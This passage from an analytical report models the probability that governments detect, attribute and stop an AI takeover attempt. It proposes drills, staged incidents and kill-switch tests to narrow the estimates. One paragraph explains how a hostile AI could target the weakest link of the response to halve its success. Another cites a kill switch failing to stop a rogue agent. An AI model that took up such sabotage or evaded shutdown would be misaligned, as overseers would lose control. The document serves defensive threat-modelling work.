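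The last row shows the chance of success, which is lower than the chance of mobilisation. In the open attack, the chance that officials decide on a measure against the AI system is about 0.43 (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8), twice the chance that they decide on one and it works. The chance of any large mobilisation is higher, because a government that wrongly blamed China would mobilise too.

### Correlation and interference

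Multiplying the chances works when each one is estimated on the assumption that the earlier links held, as in the table. Analysts who estimate the links separately also have to consider whether the links tend to hold or fail together. Suppose a government is equally likely to be well prepared, with a 0.9 chance of success at each of four links, or badly prepared, with a 0.3 chance at each. The average chance at each link is 0.6, and multiplying the four averages gives 0.13. But the true chance that all four links hold is 0.33, the average of 0.66 for a well-prepared government and 0.008 for a badly prepared one. Because good preparation helps at every link, multiplying separate estimates can understate the chance that the whole response succeeds.

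Links can also be negatively correlated. A small incident might have a 0.3 chance of convincing people and leave a 0.9 chance that their measures would work, while a large one might have a 0.9 chance of convincing them and leave a 0.3 chance that their measures would work. If both sizes are equally likely, the average for each link is again 0.6. Multiplying the averages gives a 0.36 chance that both links hold, but the true chance is 0.27 for either size (0.3 × 0.9). People who expect a convincing disaster to come too late are worried about this kind of correlation.

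A hostile AI system might deliberately interfere with the links. It could target whichever of the four was easiest to damage, because halving the chance that any one link holds halves the chance of the whole response. If each link had a 0.8 chance of holding, for example, halving one would reduce the overall chance from 0.41 to 0.20.

Defenders gain the most from improving a weak link in the response. Raising a link's chance of success from 0.3 to 0.6 doubles the chance that the whole response succeeds, but raising it from 0.9 to 1 increases that chance by only a ninth. A government that already has good monitoring might therefore gain more from deciding who can order a shutdown than from more monitoring.

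The calculation covers a single attempt, but there could be many. If each attempt independently had a 0.66 chance of being stopped, the chance of stopping five in a row would be only about 0.12. However, a failed attempt could serve as a warning and improve the response to the next.

### Which observations would narrow the range?

In the 2026 incidents, OpenAI noticed the Hugging Face breach in about a week but took almost two months to notice the Medicare breach. These cases provide some evidence about how long people take to notice a problem, but not about how many breaches nobody noticed. Outside testers could stage harmless incidents without telling the monitoring staff and count how many the staff caught. Even a good result would leave some doubt, because catching 45 out of 50 is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 78 to 97 per cent.

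Exercises could provide better evidence about what players believe if nobody told them who was responsible. Organisers could give several groups the same imperfect evidence and record how long each took to reach a conclusion and how often the conclusions were right. Smith and colleagues plan to repeat their scenario with changes such as giving participants a quick way to attribute the attack. Comparing groups with and without this help would show how much it affected their choices, especially about China.

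A government could test its decision-making by holding unannounced drills and measuring how long it takes to find the person with authority and get a clear order. Other useful evidence would be whether governments had named that person, published the conditions that would trigger a response and set up a working line to Beijing. This evidence would not prove that a president would accept the harm from a real shutdown, but a country where nobody knows who can give the order probably belongs near the bottom of the range.

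Operators can test whether an order to stop an AI system works. The Eurasia Review article recommends that military users withdraw a system's authority under difficult conditions, check independent records to confirm that it has stopped, and show that people can keep essential services running without it. Failures would also be informative. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* mentions a case in which a kill switch failed to stop a rogue agent and a start-up paused its testing.

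Researchers would need several years of measurements to detect a gradual loss of control. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people overrule AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision each system handles. People might overrule the AI less often because its advice had improved, so researchers would also need to slip in bad recommendations and see whether anyone rejected them.

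If such tests showed that every link had a chance between 0.6 and 0.8, the overall chance would be between 0.13 and 0.41. That range is much narrower than 0.008 to 0.66, but its upper end is still about three times its lower end. An AI system attempting a takeover would probably be more capable than those used in the tests, so the real chance could be lower unless the defences had improved as well.
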